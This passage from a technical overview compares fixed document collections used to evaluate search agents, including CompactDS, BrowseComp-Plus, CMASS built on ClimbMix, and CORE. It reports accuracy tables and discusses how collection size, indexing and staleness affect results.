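A better ranking of the same pages could not have closed that gap either. The re-ranker that was given the correct answer reached 63.1% on MMLU Pro with CompactDS and 48.2% with Google. CompactDS found more useful text for these questions, but it is unclear from this test how much of the difference came from the limits of Google's index and how much from blocked pages.

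Google found documents that CompactDS lacked, especially PDFs such as lecture notes. On MMLU Pro, PDFs alone gave 42.4% and web pages alone gave 41.0%. On AGI Eval, PDFs alone did no better than no retrieval.

Lyu and colleagues also combined the passages from CompactDS and Google, which raised MMLU Pro from 53.1% to 53.5%, MATH from 55.9% to 56.4% and GPQA from 32.4% to 33.0%. Each gain is six questions or fewer, so Google's documents added little once the model had CompactDS.

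### A small collection for testing search agents

*BrowseComp-Plus* uses a fixed collection for a different purpose, comparing search agents and retrievers on the same documents. Its researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, along with the answer, and had it find web pages that supported every clue. They dropped a question if o3 failed, if a program couldn't save one of the pages, or if human checkers couldn't confirm the evidence. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence, and 830 questions remained.

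The collection also needed pages that look relevant but aren't, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and saved the Google results for them through SerpApi. The collection has 100,195 documents, averaging six evidence documents and 76 misleading ones per question.

The table shows each model's accuracy with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent dense retriever.

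| Model | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The dense retriever improved every model's accuracy, and GPT-5 needed slightly fewer searches with it. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures when it had to search must have come from not finding or not seeing the evidence.

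Part of this problem arose because agents in the main test saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The collection is also much easier to search than the web. Nearly all its documents were included because they relate to a test question, so an agent has little unrelated text to search through. The selection process removed questions whose evidence o3 couldn't find or a program couldn't save, and those are among the hardest for a real search agent.

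### How secure is the dense retriever's lead?

To test whether a larger collection would change the result, the researchers added educational web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million documents. This is about 98 times the original size, though they describe it as about ten times. For Qwen3 32B, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 but fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever. The researchers suggest that BM25 improved because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. The dense retriever got worse because some of the new pages displaced useful ones.

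The dense retriever still did better, and *BrowseComp-Plus* concludes that the smaller collection is adequate for comparisons. But the retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The test included only two models, and both scored about 10% or less, so it is unclear how much a strong agent's results would change.

How a program indexes the documents can matter even more. In *Self-Evolving Search Index*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra descriptions of the documents for the retriever to match against. The model practiced on queries it had generated, without access to the test questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 58.9% with BM25 and from 44.9% to 55.2% with the dense retriever.

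BM25 thus went from well behind the dense retriever to slightly ahead of it on the same documents. The dense retriever's original lead came from that index, so it doesn't show that BM25 is always worse for search agents.

### CMASS and a collection of 553 million documents

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues wanted a collection that nobody had built around test questions, so they used ClimbMix, 553 million documents that Nvidia had assembled to train language models. Its BM25 index takes up 559 gigabytes. They had difficulty finding questions whose answers were in ClimbMix.

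The researchers took existing questions from four sources. Language models split each question into separate facts and searched ClimbMix for evidence of each fact. Other models looked for alternative answers, and a person reviewed the results. The first full version, CMASS v1.0, has 423 questions. The researchers revised 180 of them, including 23 whose answers they changed.

Only 80 of the 830 questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* passed this process, although ClimbMix has about 5,500 times as many documents as the collection made for those questions. This suggests that even a very large collection can lack some of the facts needed for hard questions, or make them very difficult to find. ClimbMix may still contain answers to some of the remaining questions, because the researchers required evidence for every clue and their BM25 searches may have missed some of it.

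The table shows how two models did with and without search. DeepSearchQA questions require complete lists of answers, and some Total Recall QA questions require adding up or comparing many facts.

| Source of questions | GPT-6.1 Sol, no search | GPT-6.1 Sol, search | Qwen 3.5 9B, no search | Qwen 3.5 9B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | 52.5% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.4% | 90.1% | 12.7% | 39.4% |
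| Total Recall QA | 86.8% | 94.1% | 39.7% | 57.4% |
| HotpotQA | 89.7% | 94.6% | 27.5% | 70.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol already knew or could work out most of the answers, so search had the most room to help on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. A fixed collection gives every agent the same evidence to search, but it can't control for what a model remembers. On DeepSearchQA, the model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, although its searches found evidence for only 75.7% of the required facts.

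GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions when it had to search. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues put the supporting documents into its prompt, it answered 32 of those 34 correctly. So finding and selecting the evidence was still the main difficulty for a strong model.

CMASS gives up some realism too. Its questions and documents are in English, and it excludes every question that the researchers couldn't fully support from ClimbMix. They tested only BM25, so their results don't show whether a dense retriever would do better among 553 million documents.

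### How much does the size of the collection matter?

In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with the same dense retriever on collections of very different sizes. CORE is software that runs a model's searches and shows it only the most relevant part of each passage. With CORE, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on *BrowseComp-Plus* and 68.4% on an earlier set of 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions adapted to ClimbMix.

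The drop is large, but some of it may come from the choice and rewording of the 57 questions. Collection size can't be the only cause of difficulty, because GPT-5.4 scored just 51.3% on BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which searches about 6 million Wikipedia articles, far fewer than the number of documents in ClimbMix. ClimbMix often repeats the same fact in many documents, which gives an agent more than one chance to find it, while Wikipedia may contain it only once.

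A small collection can also hide differences between search methods. With GPT-5.4, CORE beat OpenResearcher, another program for running searches, by 3.5 points on the small collection and by 12.3 points on ClimbMix. The 12.3-point lead comes from only seven questions, but CORE led with all three models tested.

### Keeping a fixed collection current

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that some answers in their source datasets were out of date, and they expect fixed collections to diverge from the live web over time. CompactDS has the same problem, since its newer copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023.

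Replacing a whole collection takes a lot of computing. Computing vectors for CompactDS would take about 32 days on eight graphics processors at the speed Karpukhin and colleagues reached with DPR's Wikipedia passages. Newer processors are faster, but CompactDS has longer passages and uses a larger model in its second stage. A developer could save time by processing only new and changed pages. That would keep the answers more current, but scores from before and after each update would not be exactly comparable.
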